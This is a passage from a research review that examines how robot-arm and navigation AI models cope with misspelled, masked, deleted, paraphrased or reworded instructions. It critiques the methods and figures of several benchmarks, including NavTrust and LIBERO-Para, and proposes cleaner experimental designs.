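In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied 17 kinds of disturbance to LIBERO robot-arm tasks, three of them to the instructions. One group, which they call adversarial prompts, includes typing errors, characters misread by scanning software, social media tags, irrelevant clauses and reversed sentiment. In their example, the request for a black bowl begins "I think you can do IT, maybe?" and spells the object "bBBowl". This adds doubt, a capitalised pronoun, an extra comma and a misspelled object name at once.

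OpenVLA, a VLA that generates movements as a sequence of tokens, succeeded 49.3% of the time on the adversarial prompts, compared with 57.7% when synonyms replaced the original words and 59.1% when the sentence structure changed. It is unclear how much the misspellings contributed to the lower success rate on the adversarial prompts. The effect of punctuation is equally hard to isolate, because the sentence-structure group combines punctuation changes with reordered phrases and added clauses.

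Even the comparison between groups needs caution. Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, a method that paints over distracting parts of the camera image but leaves the instruction unchanged. With OpenVLA as the underlying model, it raised success on the adversarial prompts to 62.6%. Either the cleaner image helped the model handle adversarial prompts, or a difference of 13 points can arise from something other than the text, including chance.

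The examples in *STRONG-VLA* (2026) come closer to testing one edit at a time. In one, question marks and slashes interrupt the words, so that "basket" becomes "bas///ket", and a space splits "pick" in two. A person can read this easily, but a tokenizer would have to divide the words differently. Another example gives the whole prompt twice in a row, including the fixed question "What action should the robot take to...", whereas a person stressing something would be more likely to repeat a word or a short phrase ("the red one, the RED one").

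*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) instead has a language model rewrite the instructions, for example by adding irrelevant context or describing an object by its use. These edits change too much to show the effect of a typing error. A more direct test could compare the uncorrected requests that Watts and Cui collected from people with copies in which only the typing errors are corrected, using the same object arrangements for both.

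Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues include bold type or spoken stress among their instruction edits. Speech raises an additional problem because many systems convert it to text before the policy receives it. In real-robot trials, Guo and colleagues attribute failures under disturbed instructions to speech-parsing errors, which gave the policy the wrong words and led robots to place a cup "beside" the table. Even when every word is right, an ordinary transcript of "the red cup" is the same whichever word the speaker stressed. The people who recorded the RxR routes presumably stressed some words too, but an agent that reads only the transcripts cannot learn from that stress.

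## Masking function words and other seemingly redundant words

A misspelled or capitalised word still gives the agent something to work with. Masking removes the word altogether, so the agent has to manage with the rest of the instruction and what its camera shows. How much the loss should matter depends on contextual redundancy. A word is contextually redundant if the other words and the scene already settle which route the writer meant:

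P(route | all words, scene) = P(route | remaining words, scene)

### What a reader can still recover

Take an invented instruction: "Go out of the kitchen, turn left at the piano and walk up the stairs to the bedroom."

| Removed | What remains |
|---|---|
| Function words | "Go ___ ___ ___ kitchen, turn left ___ ___ piano ___ walk ___ ___ stairs ___ ___ bedroom" |
| Objects and rooms | "Go out of the ___, turn left at the ___ and walk up the ___ to the ___" |
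| Directions | "Go ___ ___ the kitchen, turn ___ at the piano and walk ___ the stairs to the bedroom" |

Without the function words, a reader who has never seen the house can still work out most of the route, but can't tell whether to walk into or out of the kitchen, or whether to take the stairs up or down. Someone standing in the kitchen would know to walk out of it, and would also know to go up if the stairs only go up. "Out of" and "up" are missing from two rows of the table because they are both function words and direction words.

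When the objects are masked, a reader who is not in the house can guess "stairs" and little else. A reader in the house can tell that the first blank must be the room they are standing in, but "turn left at the ___" could mean any opening on the left. Masking the directions is a problem mainly for the reader outside the house, who can't tell whether the missing word is "left" or "right". A reader at the piano can look both ways and see where the stairs are, unless there are stairs on both sides.

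Whether a word is redundant also depends on which other words are missing. A reader can do without "left", or perhaps without "stairs", but not without both. An agent that copes when any one word is missing can therefore still fail when many are missing together.

Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, tested whether an explicit stop phrase is redundant for HAMT, a transformer-based navigation agent. They led HAMT along part of a route and cut the instruction off at that point. HAMT's average probability of stopping was 0.65 when the text ended there and 0.72 when they added an explicit phrase such as "This is your destination." Both figures were well above the probability of stopping when the instruction continued with another move, so the end of the text was already a strong signal to stop and the explicit phrase added little.

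### NavTrust's masking results

Jiang and colleagues report that 50% masking lowered success on English RxR routes by 12 percentage points for NaVid, 21 for Uni-NaVid and 28 for ETPNav. ETPNav's clean success rate on RxR is 56%, so it lost half of its successes. Uni-NaVid, which reaches 55% to 59% on clean English instructions, lost more than a third. At 100% masking, all three came close to navigating at random.

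It is unclear which words these percentages refer to. Jiang and colleagues define the test as replacing "non-essential tokens", such as stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and adjectives with little spatial relevance. But in discussing the results, they describe "random masking" that removes "lexical anchors". They do not define that term, but it suggests landmarks such as "sofa" and "stairs" rather than non-essential words. Their project site gives no masking rule, word list or link to code.

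If the masking covered only non-essential words, the agents still had every noun and nearly every verb and turn, even at 100% masking. A person could follow "kitchen, turn left, piano, stairs, bedroom", so near-random navigation would be a serious failure. The mask symbols might have caused such a failure, since some tokenizers split each symbol into pieces. The word list might also have been too broad. Common stopword lists include "up", "down", "into" and "out", and masking those words removes information about the route.

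If the masked words were chosen at random from the whole instruction, the 100% setting left no words. Any agent that depends on its instructions should then navigate almost at random, so the result would not show whether function words matter. The 50% setting would have removed many landmarks and turns. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) counted about 16% object words and 6.5% direction words in English RxR instructions, which averaged 111 words in their data. Masking half the words at random would remove about 9 of the 18 object words and 3 or 4 of the 7 direction words in an average instruction.

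Random selection from a list of non-essential words would reconcile "random" with the definition, but it would not explain "lexical anchors". The collapse at 100% is easiest to explain if the whole instruction was masked, because that doesn't require a hidden fault in three quite different agents. Without the word list or the edited instructions, this is a guess, and the figures can't count as evidence that the agents depend on function words. Whichever words were masked, ETPNav lost the most, provided that all three agents received the same edits.

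Jiang and colleagues also tested masking on a real robot in a robotics lab. With a clean instruction, ETPNav and Uni-NaVid each reached the goal in 25 steps, where a step is one forward move or one turn. With a masked instruction, Uni-NaVid took 41 steps and ETPNav failed. The two agents ranked the same way in simulation, but Jiang and colleagues report only one outcome per agent and condition and do not give the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds on half of its masked attempts would fail a single trial half the time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to ETPNav's rigid tokenizer, but such a small trial cannot establish the cause.

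### Objects and directions against random words

An older experiment by Zhu and colleagues has a control that NavTrust lacks. They tested nine agents on three datasets, masking every noun in each instruction and, in a separate run, masking the same number of randomly chosen words as a control. They made the same comparison for six direction words ("left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop"). They averaged the random-masking results over five repetitions.

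The table shows four of the agents. EnvDrop is an older design without a transformer, and ARC follows street routes in the Touchdown dataset. The changes are percentages of each agent's clean score, so a 21% loss from 53.3% is about 11 percentage points.

| Agent and dataset | Clean SR | Objects masked | As many random words | Directions masked | As many random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, R2R | 49.8% | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
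| Recurrent VLN-BERT, R2R | 53.3% | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| HAMT, RxR | 52.5% | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
| ARC, Touchdown | 15.2% | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |

Masking object words hurt every indoor agent more than masking the same number of random words, and so did masking direction words. Outdoors, masking object words did less harm than masking random words. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the street agents' image features were too weak for busy scenes, in which case the object words would have been of little use to them. ARC's 90% loss may have a narrower cause, since ARC has a separate component that decides when to stop and "stop" was one of the masked words.

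Indoors, masking object words lowers success more than masking direction words, partly because instructions contain more object words. An R2R instruction has about six object words and two direction words. Recurrent VLN-BERT lost about 3.6% of its successes per object word masked and 7% per direction word. On RxR, HAMT lost 1.8% and 3.9%. When Taioli and colleagues swapped words, one wrong direction also hurt their agent more than one wrong object.

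Masking random words is the closest this experiment comes to masking function words, but the random picks also include content words. In one published example, they included "left" and "stop" as well as "toward" and two instances of "the". On R2R, about 27% of random picks would be objects or directions. At the per-word losses given above, masking those words alone would account for about 7 of the 8% that Recurrent VLN-BERT lost, which leaves almost nothing for the other words. For HAMT on RxR, the same calculation accounts for only about 10 of the 23%, so the other words probably mattered there. This estimate is crude because it assumes a fixed loss for each masked word, and the other words include verbs and adjectives as well as function words.

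### Agents that seemed to need only nouns

Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, masked R2R instructions by part of speech and compared two ways of choosing a route. A sequential agent picks one step at a time, while a path-ranking agent picks the path that best matches the instruction from up to 30 complete candidates. The table gives success rates in buildings the agents had not seen in training.

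| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT (path-ranking) | AirBERT (path-ranking) | Recurrent VLN-BERT (sequential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| Nouns masked | 43.7% | 49.9% | 43.9% |
| Adjectives masked | 55.8% | 65.8% | 59.2% |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.6% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| 13 spatial words masked | 55.6% | 64.6% | 49.6% |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.1% | 66.0% | 46.7% |

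Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the instructions did not reduce VLN-BERT's performance. Hahn and colleagues conclude that some top models rely only on nouns. Their explanation is that an agent that sees whole paths can match the landmarks in the text to those along each path, so it doesn't need the turn directions.

VLN-BERT used more than the nouns, though. Its success rate was 43.7% with only the nouns masked and 30.2% with the entire instruction masked. The other words therefore added about 13 points when the nouns were missing, even though masking verbs, adjectives or spatial words alone barely lowered success, so those words were redundant only when the nouns were present. The 30.2% also shows how often an agent can succeed without any words when it has complete paths to choose from. Hahn and colleagues report 13% for an agent that picks a random direction, although they measured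 that on a different set of routes.

The sequential agent used more of the instruction. Masking "left" and "right" lowered its performance by 8 points and swapping them lowered it by 16, as one would expect if it acted on those words.

Its result on the longer spatial list comes closest to direct evidence about function words. Besides "left" and "right", the list has eleven words, mostly prepositions such as "through", "past", "toward" and "up". Masking these as well lowered performance by another 5 points. The eleven words make up about 6% of the words in R2R, while "left" and "right" make up 7%, so each occurrence mattered nearly as much to this agent as a "left" or "right". The test had roughly 2,300 instructions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

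The two kinds of word that Jiang and colleagues call non-essential are adjectives and stopwords. Masking all the adjectives lowered the three agents' scores by between 0.1 and 3.6 points. If NavTrust masked only non-essential words, the collapse at 100% masking must have come mainly from the stopwords, the mask symbols or both.

### Deleting words instead of masking them

Deleting a word, unlike masking it, leaves no symbol in its place. *Walk and Read Less* (Qin, Burns and colleagues, 2025) deletes parts of the instruction to save computation. A common method keeps the tokens that receive the most attention. The paper found that navigation models tend to give high attention to punctuation and to function words such as "the", so this method keeps commas and deletes landmarks. Qin and colleagues instead had a language model, Llama 3, label each word in the training vocabulary as relevant or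 irrelevant to navigation, and deleted the irrelevant words first. In one example, this preserved "couch", "enter" and "doors". They report that agents still functioned normally at higher deletion rates than with the attention method.

This gives some support to the view that words a reader would call redundant are also redundant for an agent. But Qin and colleagues delete words inside the language encoder, layer by layer, after the words in each layer have exchanged information. The remaining words may already carry some of the information from "the" or "through", so an agent that never received the deleted words might do worse.

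In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (September 2026), Makowski, Gode and colleagues placed four agents built on vision-language models at points along recorded R2R routes and asked each for its next moves. They then deleted groups of one, three or five words from the instruction and measured how far the predicted movement shifted in position and angle. A word scored highly if deleting groups that contained it caused large shifts. The agents never carried out the altered moves, so the experiment measures changes in their decisions, not failed routes. For each point, the researchers had also marked the part of the instruction that mattered for the next decision.

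| Agent | Highest-scoring word lay in the marked part | No deletion had any effect |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 50.93% | 32.41% |
| AwareVLN | 41.67% | 48.15% |
| DualVLN | 40.74% | 20.37% |
| NaVILA | 34.26% | 2.78% |

CorrectNav's top-1 precision of 51% should be compared with the chance that a random word falls in the marked part, rather than with 50%, but Makowski and colleagues do not report that chance. The marked part was a whole subtask, such as "go down the stairs and turn right", so "the" and "and" would count as hits, and the measure cannot separate function words from content words. In an illustration of CorrectNav's scores, however, "through" stands out along with "stop", "kitchen" and "doors", which is consistent with the sequential agent's dependence on prepositions.

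The percentages fit 108 samples rather than the stated 100, since 55 of 108 is 50.93% and 35 of 108 is 32.41%. If there were 108 samples, the precision figure apparently includes the 35 in which CorrectNav did not respond to any deletion, where no word can be the most influential. Depending on how the scoring program treated those 35, the precision in the other 73 could be anywhere from 27% to 75%.

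Makowski and colleagues interpret AwareVLN's lack of response as robustness, arguing that the model can infer the deleted words from those nearby. They may be right, but a robot in the middle of a straight corridor will probably go forward whatever the instruction is, in which case the entire text is redundant for the next move. Deleting the whole instruction at the same points would separate the two explanations. If AwareVLN still predicted the same moves, it was not reconstructing the missing words from their neighbours.

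### A test that would isolate function words

None of these experiments removes function words as a class and compares them with an equal number of content words. A better test could take the same RxR instructions and remove, say, ten words from each in four ways:

| | Deleted | Replaced with a mask symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Ten function words | A | B |
| Ten content words | C | D |

If success is much lower in C than in A, the agent depends more on content words, as a person would. Comparing B with A shows how much the mask symbol itself lowers success. An agent that does well in A but badly in B doesn't need the function words, but is disrupted by the symbols that replace them. A small gap between A and B would be harder to interpret, because deletion also shifts every later word to an earlier position.

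Among function words, prepositions such as "through" should be tested separately from words like "the", because averaging over both could hide a large effect of masking prepositions. The masked words should also come from the same parts of the route in every condition, or a difference between conditions could reflect the position of the masked words instead of their type. Masking several random selections of words in each instruction would make the result less dependent on any one selection.

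People should follow the edited instructions in the same simulator, so that their success rate can be used to measure how redundant the missing words were, rather than relying on a stopword list. If the agent's success rate falls by 20 points and people's by only 2, the problem is the agent, but if both fall by 20, the words were not redundant.

A thousand routes would be enough to detect effects of a useful size. If deleting function words changed the outcome on 20% of routes and lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points overall, the standard error for paired rollouts would be about 1.4 points.

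Success rates alone would still be an imprecise measure of masking's effect, because errors compound along a route. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to both earlier masking studies. An agent that makes eight decisions, cannot recover from a mistake, and chooses correctly 95% of the time would complete 66% of its routes. If masking lowered its accuracy per decision to 92%, it would complete 51%, so a 3-point drop in accuracy would become a 15-point drop in success. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the agent on the correct route, as Yang and colleagues did, and recording how the missing words change the probability of each next move.

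The rollouts are still necessary because a changed decision does not always lead to failure. When Makowski and colleagues blurred the camera images in the agents' memory, CorrectNav's predicted moves changed considerably, yet it completed more routes than any of the other three agents at the heaviest blur setting.

Robot arms would need a smaller version of the test, because an instruction like "turn on the stove" has only two function words and two content words, which researchers could remove one at a time. Prepositions deserve separate attention, since changing "onto" to "on" can by itself raise an arm's success rate.

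## Synonyms, sentence form and tone

A paraphrased instruction, unlike a masked one, still contains the complete request. If a policy succeeds when told to "turn on the stove" but fails when told to "turn on the hob", missing information can't explain the failure. Kim and colleagues built LIBERO-Para (March 2026) to find out which kinds of rewording make robot arms fail.

### Ten requests reworded 4,092 times

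LIBERO-Para rewords the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, independently varying how they name objects and how they express the action. The three changes to object names are an added word ("gas stove"), an everyday synonym ("cooker") and a synonym that fits the context ("cooktop"). The ten changes to the action wording are an added adverb, two kinds of verb synonym, two changes of sentence structure and five indirect ways of asking. Each change can occur alone, and each object change can be combined with each action change, giving 3 + 10 + 30 = 43 types, most with about 100 sentences.

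Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote and checked the object and action versions, then merged them and checked the results. Fifteen people then judged whether each of 205 randomly sampled sentences would lead to the same behaviour as the original. A majority accepted 204 of them, and at least twelve people accepted 183. The other 22 were mostly indirect requests.

The check was slightly lenient because the judges saw each paraphrase next to its original. Someone who has just read "bowl" will take "container" to mean the bowl, but someone given only the new sentence might also consider the wine bottle. The generator's prompt also lists "cup" as a synonym for "bowl". A few of the failures on object synonyms may therefore be due to loose synonyms.

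Kim and colleagues ran every paraphrase five times on each of seven model configurations, or 20,460 rollouts per configuration, all in simulation.

| Model | Parameters | Original sentences | Paraphrases | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 billion | 98.8% | 76.0% | −22.8 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 97.6% | 71.4% | −26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | 7.5 billion | 96.1% | 63.7% | −32.4 |
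| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal suite only | 7.5 billion | 97.9% | 64.7% | −33.2 |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 97.8% | 62.1% | −35.7 |
| π0.5, language backbone frozen | 3.3 billion | 78.6% | 39.1% | −39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 billion | 98.2% | 46.3% | −51.9 |

Scores on the original sentences barely predict these losses. VLA-Adapter had the second-highest score on the originals but lost more than half of its successes on the paraphrases. It is the smallest model and the only one not pretrained on robot data, and either could be the reason. Size alone explains little, since OpenVLA-OFT has eight times as many parameters as X-VLA but scored only 2 or 3 points higher on the paraphrases.

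Chance can't explain drops this large over so many rollouts. But the 4,092 sentences describe only ten tasks in one scene, so the drops could be larger or smaller with other objects.

### Object names against verbs

Replacing the object's name lowered success the most. Kim and colleagues compared sentences that keep the name, or only add a word to it, with sentences that replace it. Both groups use a similar mix of action wordings, so the noun is the main difference between them. Success was 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points lower with a synonym, depending on the model. The gap was smallest for the frozen version of π0.5, which had the lowest success rate to begin with. Success for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the most robust model overall, still fell from about 89% to about 65%.

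Changes to the action had a wider range of effects. The next table gives success rates averaged over all seven models.

| Change to the action | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Turn on the stove" | 82.7% |
| Added adverb | "Carefully turn on the stove" | 70.1% |
| Everyday verb synonym | "Fire up the stove" | 66.5% |
| Contextual verb synonym | "Switch on the stove" | 64.7% |
| Polite question | "Could you turn on the stove?" | 64.2% |
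| Added clause | "Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot" | 62.7% |
| Stated need | "I need the stove turned on" | 58.6% |
| Two steps | "Go to the stove and turn it on" | 57.3% |
| Request for permission | "May I have the stove turned on?" | 57.3% |
| Hint | "The stove is still off" | 48.4% |
| Question | "Is the stove heating up?" | 48.1% |

These rates look low because each row also includes sentences that rename the object, so the first row is the right baseline for the others. Kim and colleagues label the first row's 82.7% as the original instruction, but the original sentences averaged 95.0% across the seven models, so the 82.7% apparently averages over the different object names too.

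A verb synonym lowers performance by 16 to 18 points relative to that row, about half the average drop of roughly 35 points for an object synonym. Questions and hints lower it by about 34 points, as much as an object synonym does. Some of that drop is excusable, since the human judges were also least sure about indirect requests. The 18-point drop for a polite "Could you" is harder to excuse.

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between nouns and verbs to how few things an arm can do with each object. It operates the stove only by turning it on, so the policy can choose the right movement even if the verb is unfamiliar. The ten LIBERO-Goal instructions are an extreme case, because their nouns alone distinguish all ten and a policy fine-tuned on them never needs the verb. For example, "bowl" with "plate" fits only one instruction, as does "wine bottle" with "rack".

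Verb synonyms may have done less damage than noun synonyms because the verbs were redundant in this suite. They might be just as hard for robots in a suite where the verb decides the task, such as one with both "open the drawer" and "close the drawer". Fine-tuning also gave each object only one name, which Kim and colleagues suspect makes the policies match keywords.

Changing both the object's name and the action wording lowers success more than the separate effects would suggest. With the action wording unchanged, average success with an object synonym was about 71%. Hints that kept the object's name succeeded about two-thirds of the time, a figure inferred from the published averages. If the two losses were independent, about half of the rollouts with both changes would succeed. But hints with an everyday object synonym, such as "The storage unit's middle compartment is currently shut",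 succeeded only 30.4% of the time. This resembles the masking results, in which agents often coped without one clue as long as they had another.

### Where the arm goes when it fails

A failed rollout could mean that the arm went for the right object and fumbled, or that it went somewhere else altogether. Kim and colleagues separated the two by comparing the path of the gripper in each failed rollout with the paths that had succeeded. For each model and task, they:

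1. took the gripper's position in space from every successful rollout, reduced each path to 50 points, and averaged the paths into one reference path;
2. measured how far every rollout's path lay from the reference, using dynamic time warping, a method that lines up two paths even if the arm moved along them at different speeds;
3. set a threshold at the largest distance found in any successful rollout;
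4. counted a failure as "near" if it fell within the threshold and "far" if it fell outside.

Far failures made up 79.5% to 95.5% of all failures, depending on the model. For OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on the Goal suite, 33.7% of rollouts were far failures and 1.6% were near failures, for a total failure rate of 35.3%. The threshold was the largest distance among successful rollouts, so one unusual success could cause more failures to be counted as near. When Kim and colleagues used the 90th percentile of those distances instead, far failures rose to over 98% of all failures for every model.

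One study concludes that paraphrases disrupt how the robot identifies the task and leave motor control mostly intact. But its method detects only that the arm left the reference path. An arm would also leave that path if it reached for the right bowl, dropped it and groped for it, or if it hesitated over the table.

The breakdown by paraphrase type makes their interpretation more likely. Near failures stayed rare across all types of wording, while far failures became much more common when the object had a new name. If new nouns had mainly caused fumbles, we would expect more near failures too. A more direct check would compare each failed path with the reference paths of the other nine tasks. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so it would be easy to spot an arm that put the bowl on the plate after a reworded request to put it on the stove.

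### More tasks, and a frozen backbone

Fine-tuning on more tasks barely reduced OpenVLA-OFT's sensitivity to paraphrasing. The version fine-tuned on the ten Goal tasks lost 33.2 points on the paraphrases, and the version fine-tuned on forty tasks from four suites lost 32.4. When an object had a new name, the forty-task version lost slightly more (51.0 points against 48.3).

Kim and colleagues conclude that task diversity does not improve robustness to wording. Their comparison supports this, but the thirty extra tasks also came with only one sentence each, so the model never saw two ways of asking for the same task. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about training on varied wording, which Kim and colleagues avoided because the training paraphrases might overlap with their test sentences.

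A second explanation is that fine-tuning damages what the language model knew. π0.5 has a pretrained vision-language model and a separate action expert that generates movements. Kim and colleagues froze the vision-language model and trained only the action expert. If fine-tuning had erased the connection between "stove" and "range", freezing the vision-language model should have preserved it.

The frozen version was worse in every respect. It kept 50% of its clean success rate under paraphrasing (39.1 ÷ 78.6), while the version trained as a whole kept 73%. It also had the largest share of near failures, in which the arm took roughly the right path but didn't finish the task. This fits Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the frozen language model identified some tasks correctly but the action expert couldn't carry them out.

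This comparison can't rule out damage from fine-tuning, because the frozen policy was already poor at the original tasks. A frozen language model may still represent "stove" and "range" as similar, but the action expert has to learn how to use that representation from very few sentences. It might learn to rely on a feature that the two words don't share.

It is also unclear what data the frozen version was trained on. The paper's appendix lists all four suites, but the page for the released model, cau-hai-lab's *Pi 0.5 — LIBERO-Goal (expert-only)*, lists only LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. If the model page is right, the two versions of π0.5 differ in their training data as well as in what was frozen. The OpenVLA-OFT comparison suggests that training on the extra suites makes little difference, but π0.5 could be different.

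### PRIDE: more credit for harder paraphrases

A success rate gives "carefully turn on the stove" and "Is the range hot yet?" the same weight. Kim and colleagues propose a second score, PRIDE, which combines two measures of similarity to give more credit for success on sentences further from the original instruction.

Keyword similarity, S_K, looks at content words. A text encoder turns each word into a vector, and each content word of the original is matched with the most similar word of the paraphrase:

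S_K = average over the original's content words of (highest cosine similarity to any content word in the paraphrase)

Structural similarity, S_T, compares grammar and disregards the words themselves. It starts from each sentence's dependency tree, a diagram of which word depends on which, and counts the smallest number of edits that turns one tree into the other:

S_T = 1 − (edits ÷ total number of words in both trees)

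The paraphrase distance is then

PD = 1 − (α × S_K + (1 − α) × S_T)

where α is normally 0.5. Suppose a paraphrase of "turn on the stove" keeps "turn", which scores 1.0, and the best match for "stove" scores 0.6. S_K is then 0.8. If the trees have four and six words and it takes four edits to get from one to the other, S_T is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The distance is

PD = 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.3

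A successful rollout on this sentence earns 0.3 and a failed one earns 0.

The published PRIDE scores run from 32.0 to 69.2, and these cannot be plain averages of such credits. The distances that Kim and colleagues report for the 43 types average about 0.24, so a model that never failed would score only 24 out of 100. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the formula for the final score. Kim and colleagues do write on their project page that PRIDE weights success by difficulty, which suggests

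PRIDE = 100 × (sum of PD over successful rollouts) ÷ (sum of PD over all rollouts)

A perfect model would then score 100. A model that succeeds on a sentence with distance 0.1 and fails on one with distance 0.3 would have a success rate of 50% and a PRIDE of 25. This formula is an inference, but it gives scores on the right scale. PRIDE would also fall below the success rate whenever a model does worse on harder sentences, as all seven models did.

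Success tended to fall as the distance grew, with a correlation across paraphrase types of −0.67 to −0.88, depending on the model. The distance also picks up some differences that general-purpose text measures miss. For example, METEOR, a score from machine translation, rates "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer" as no further from the original than the same request with "carefully" added, although success was about 11 points lower with the "Find the cabinet" wording.

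PRIDE adds less as a summary of a model, because it ranks the seven configurations in the same order as the success rate. Kim and colleagues also calculate how far the success rate overstates robustness, as (SR − PRIDE) ÷ SR. The result is 22.0% for VLA-Adapter and 8.4% for π0.5, and they take a low value as a sign of more uniform robustness. But OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on the Goal suite has a value of only 9.1%, even though it lost 48 points when the instruction used a new name for the object. It handles changes of sentence structure fairly well, and at α = 0.5 the credit it gets for those is enough to hide its trouble with nouns.

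As α rises, shifting weight from structure to keywords, every model's score falls, and the two OpenVLA-OFT versions' scores fall fastest. Above α = 0.9, X-VLA scores higher than the four-suite OpenVLA-OFT version. Reporting PRIDE at α = 0 and α = 1 would be more informative than reporting only the mixed score.

### Changing one word

Changing a single word can affect a robot's success rate in ways that averages over a hundred sentences don't show. Watts and Cui searched for sentences that differ by one edit but have very different success rates. In the most striking LIBERO example, π0.5 succeeded in all 50 trials with "switch on the stove" and in one of 50 with "switch on the hot plate". They tested each wording once on each of 50 arrangements of the objects.

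"Hot plate" failed wherever it appeared, including where it named the place to put something. One possible reason is that many of the LIBERO scenes contain a plate, and a policy that matches keywords might reach for that instead. If so, "hob" should do much better than "hot plate", and a recording of the failures would show the arm moving towards the plate.

Other edits were just as small:

- Replacing "plate" with "dish" cost π0.5 56 points and π0 19.
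- π0 succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% without "purple". On another task, adding "purple" to the eggplant lowered its success by 30 points.
- "Black keyboard" did 42 points better than "keyboard" with π0, but "yellow plate" did 22 points worse than "plate".
- "pepsi" beat "soda" by 39 points, apart from the effect of its capital letter.

For π0, adding a colour tended to help when the object's name was missing from the robot training data and to hurt when the name was familiar. Perhaps the policy can use the colour to identify the object when it has not learned the noun well. For π0.5 on LIBERO, adding a colour only lowered success.

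"Dish" is a debatable case. Kim and colleagues told their checking model to reject it because it could mean the plate or the bowl. Watts and Cui also removed eight of 23 significant sets of π0.5 results by hand because an ambiguous wording did worse in them. They therefore presumably judged "dish" to be clear in the scenes they kept.

Familiar wording did not guarantee success either. In one LIBERO pair, the policy succeeded 100% of the time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove", the standard instruction for a task in the Goal suite. The pair may come from another kitchen where the policy had learned to connect the standard instruction with something else.

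Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs with π0.5 and counted a difference as significant if it reached 18 points and had a p-value below 0.05. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they note that about 21 pairs would pass by chance (426 × 0.05). The largest effects would survive even the strictest common correction, which divides the p-value threshold by 426. With 50 rollouts per wording, a gap of about 39 points would still pass, and the gaps for "hot plate" (98 points) and "dish" (56 points) are well above that. Individual differences of around 20 points, such as the 20-point drop with "black bowl", are much less certain.

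Among pairs from tasks used in fine-tuning, 44% showed a significant swing, compared with 5% of pairs from other tasks, which is the rate expected by chance alone. A language model had picked the pairs because earlier results made them look promising, so the 44% figure does not apply to one-word edits in general. The difference between the two groups is still large, and Watts and Cui suggest that performance after fine-tuning depends on memorised phrasings, so changing a single word can disrupt it.

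On unfamiliar tasks, the policy succeeded 52% of the time with the standard sentence, 50% with natural rewordings and 48% with deliberately convoluted ones. On tasks from fine-tuning, convoluted wording cut success from 97% to 47%. A policy that paid little attention to the instruction on unfamiliar tasks would show the same pattern, so the 5% doesn't mean that the policy understood those tasks regardless of wording.

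### Searching for the best wording

If a single word can make a robot fail a task, rewording the instruction might help it succeed. For each task, Watts and Cui had a vision-language model write 16 rewordings, scored each in simulation and showed the model the scores. They ran three rounds of this process and kept the wording with the highest score.

π0 scored 21 points higher on five tasks whose nouns all occur in the robot training data than on seven tasks that each had at least one new noun. With the best wording found for each task, the gap was 3 points.

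The best of about 48 scores may be high by chance, so Watts and Cui retested the best-scoring wordings on six object arrangements that they had not used to choose them. The gain over the standard wording was the same as on the 18 arrangements they had used. The number of tasks is a bigger concern than the number of rollouts, since one unusual task in a group of five or seven can shift the group's average by several points.

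The result shows that the arm could already see and move well enough to do many of the unfamiliar tasks. It does not show that π0 understood the sentences that worked, because a search over many wordings can find one that happens to trigger the right movement. A person instructing the robot can't know which wording that is, so they still face the 21-point gap.

The search also raised π0.5's success rate on tasks outside its fine-tuning from 52% to 66%. Wording therefore mattered somewhat on those tasks too, even though single edits had almost no detectable effect.

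### How people actually ask

The 43 types in LIBERO-Para have about equal weight, which is useful for diagnosis but doesn't match how people talk. Over half of the sentences (52%) replace an object's name. From Kim and colleagues' breakdown, π0.5 succeeded about 88% of the time when the name stayed and 56% when it changed. If q is the share of requests with a new object name, then

expected success ≈ (1 − q) × 88 + q × 56

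At q = 0.52 this gives 71%, the published score. If users changed the name only one time in ten, the same policy would score 85%, even though its weakness would be unchanged.

Watts and Cui also tested what is probably the same version of π0.5 on ten tasks from its fine-tuning suites, using rewordings that a language model had written to sound like a person's request. It succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% on LIBERO-Para. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because their tasks come from more than one suite and some of the scenes may give the policy more visual help in recognising the task. Both figures are valid, but LIBERO-Para's average is not a reliable forecast of how often a robot will obey its buyer.

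Requests from real people were harder for π0. Watts and Cui showed acquaintances aged 11 to 85 a video of each finished task, without the standard instruction, and asked how they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot to do it. π0 succeeded on 23.0% of rollouts with their wording, against 36.1% with the standard instructions. Its success rate was about as low, at 24.5%, with sentences that a language model had deliberately made convoluted. The 36.1% comes from a single sentence for each of twelve tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

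*Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (2026) reports a drop of nearly 20% when people reworded the instructions for VLAs. This relative drop is smaller than π0's of about 36%, but π0 started from a much lower rate, and the tasks differ.

The same work also added irrelevant text to instructions. Random text lowered performance by no more than 10%, while text that resembled robot commands lowered it by about 50%. A policy that relies on familiar keywords would behave this way, since command-like text contains more of them than random text does. A person might also be slower to pick out the real request from command-like text, so without a human comparison, the whole 50% drop can't be counted as a failure of language understanding.

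### Four tones of voice on long routes

Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to rewrite instructions in four tones. All three navigation agents succeeded less often on the English RxR routes with each of these tones.

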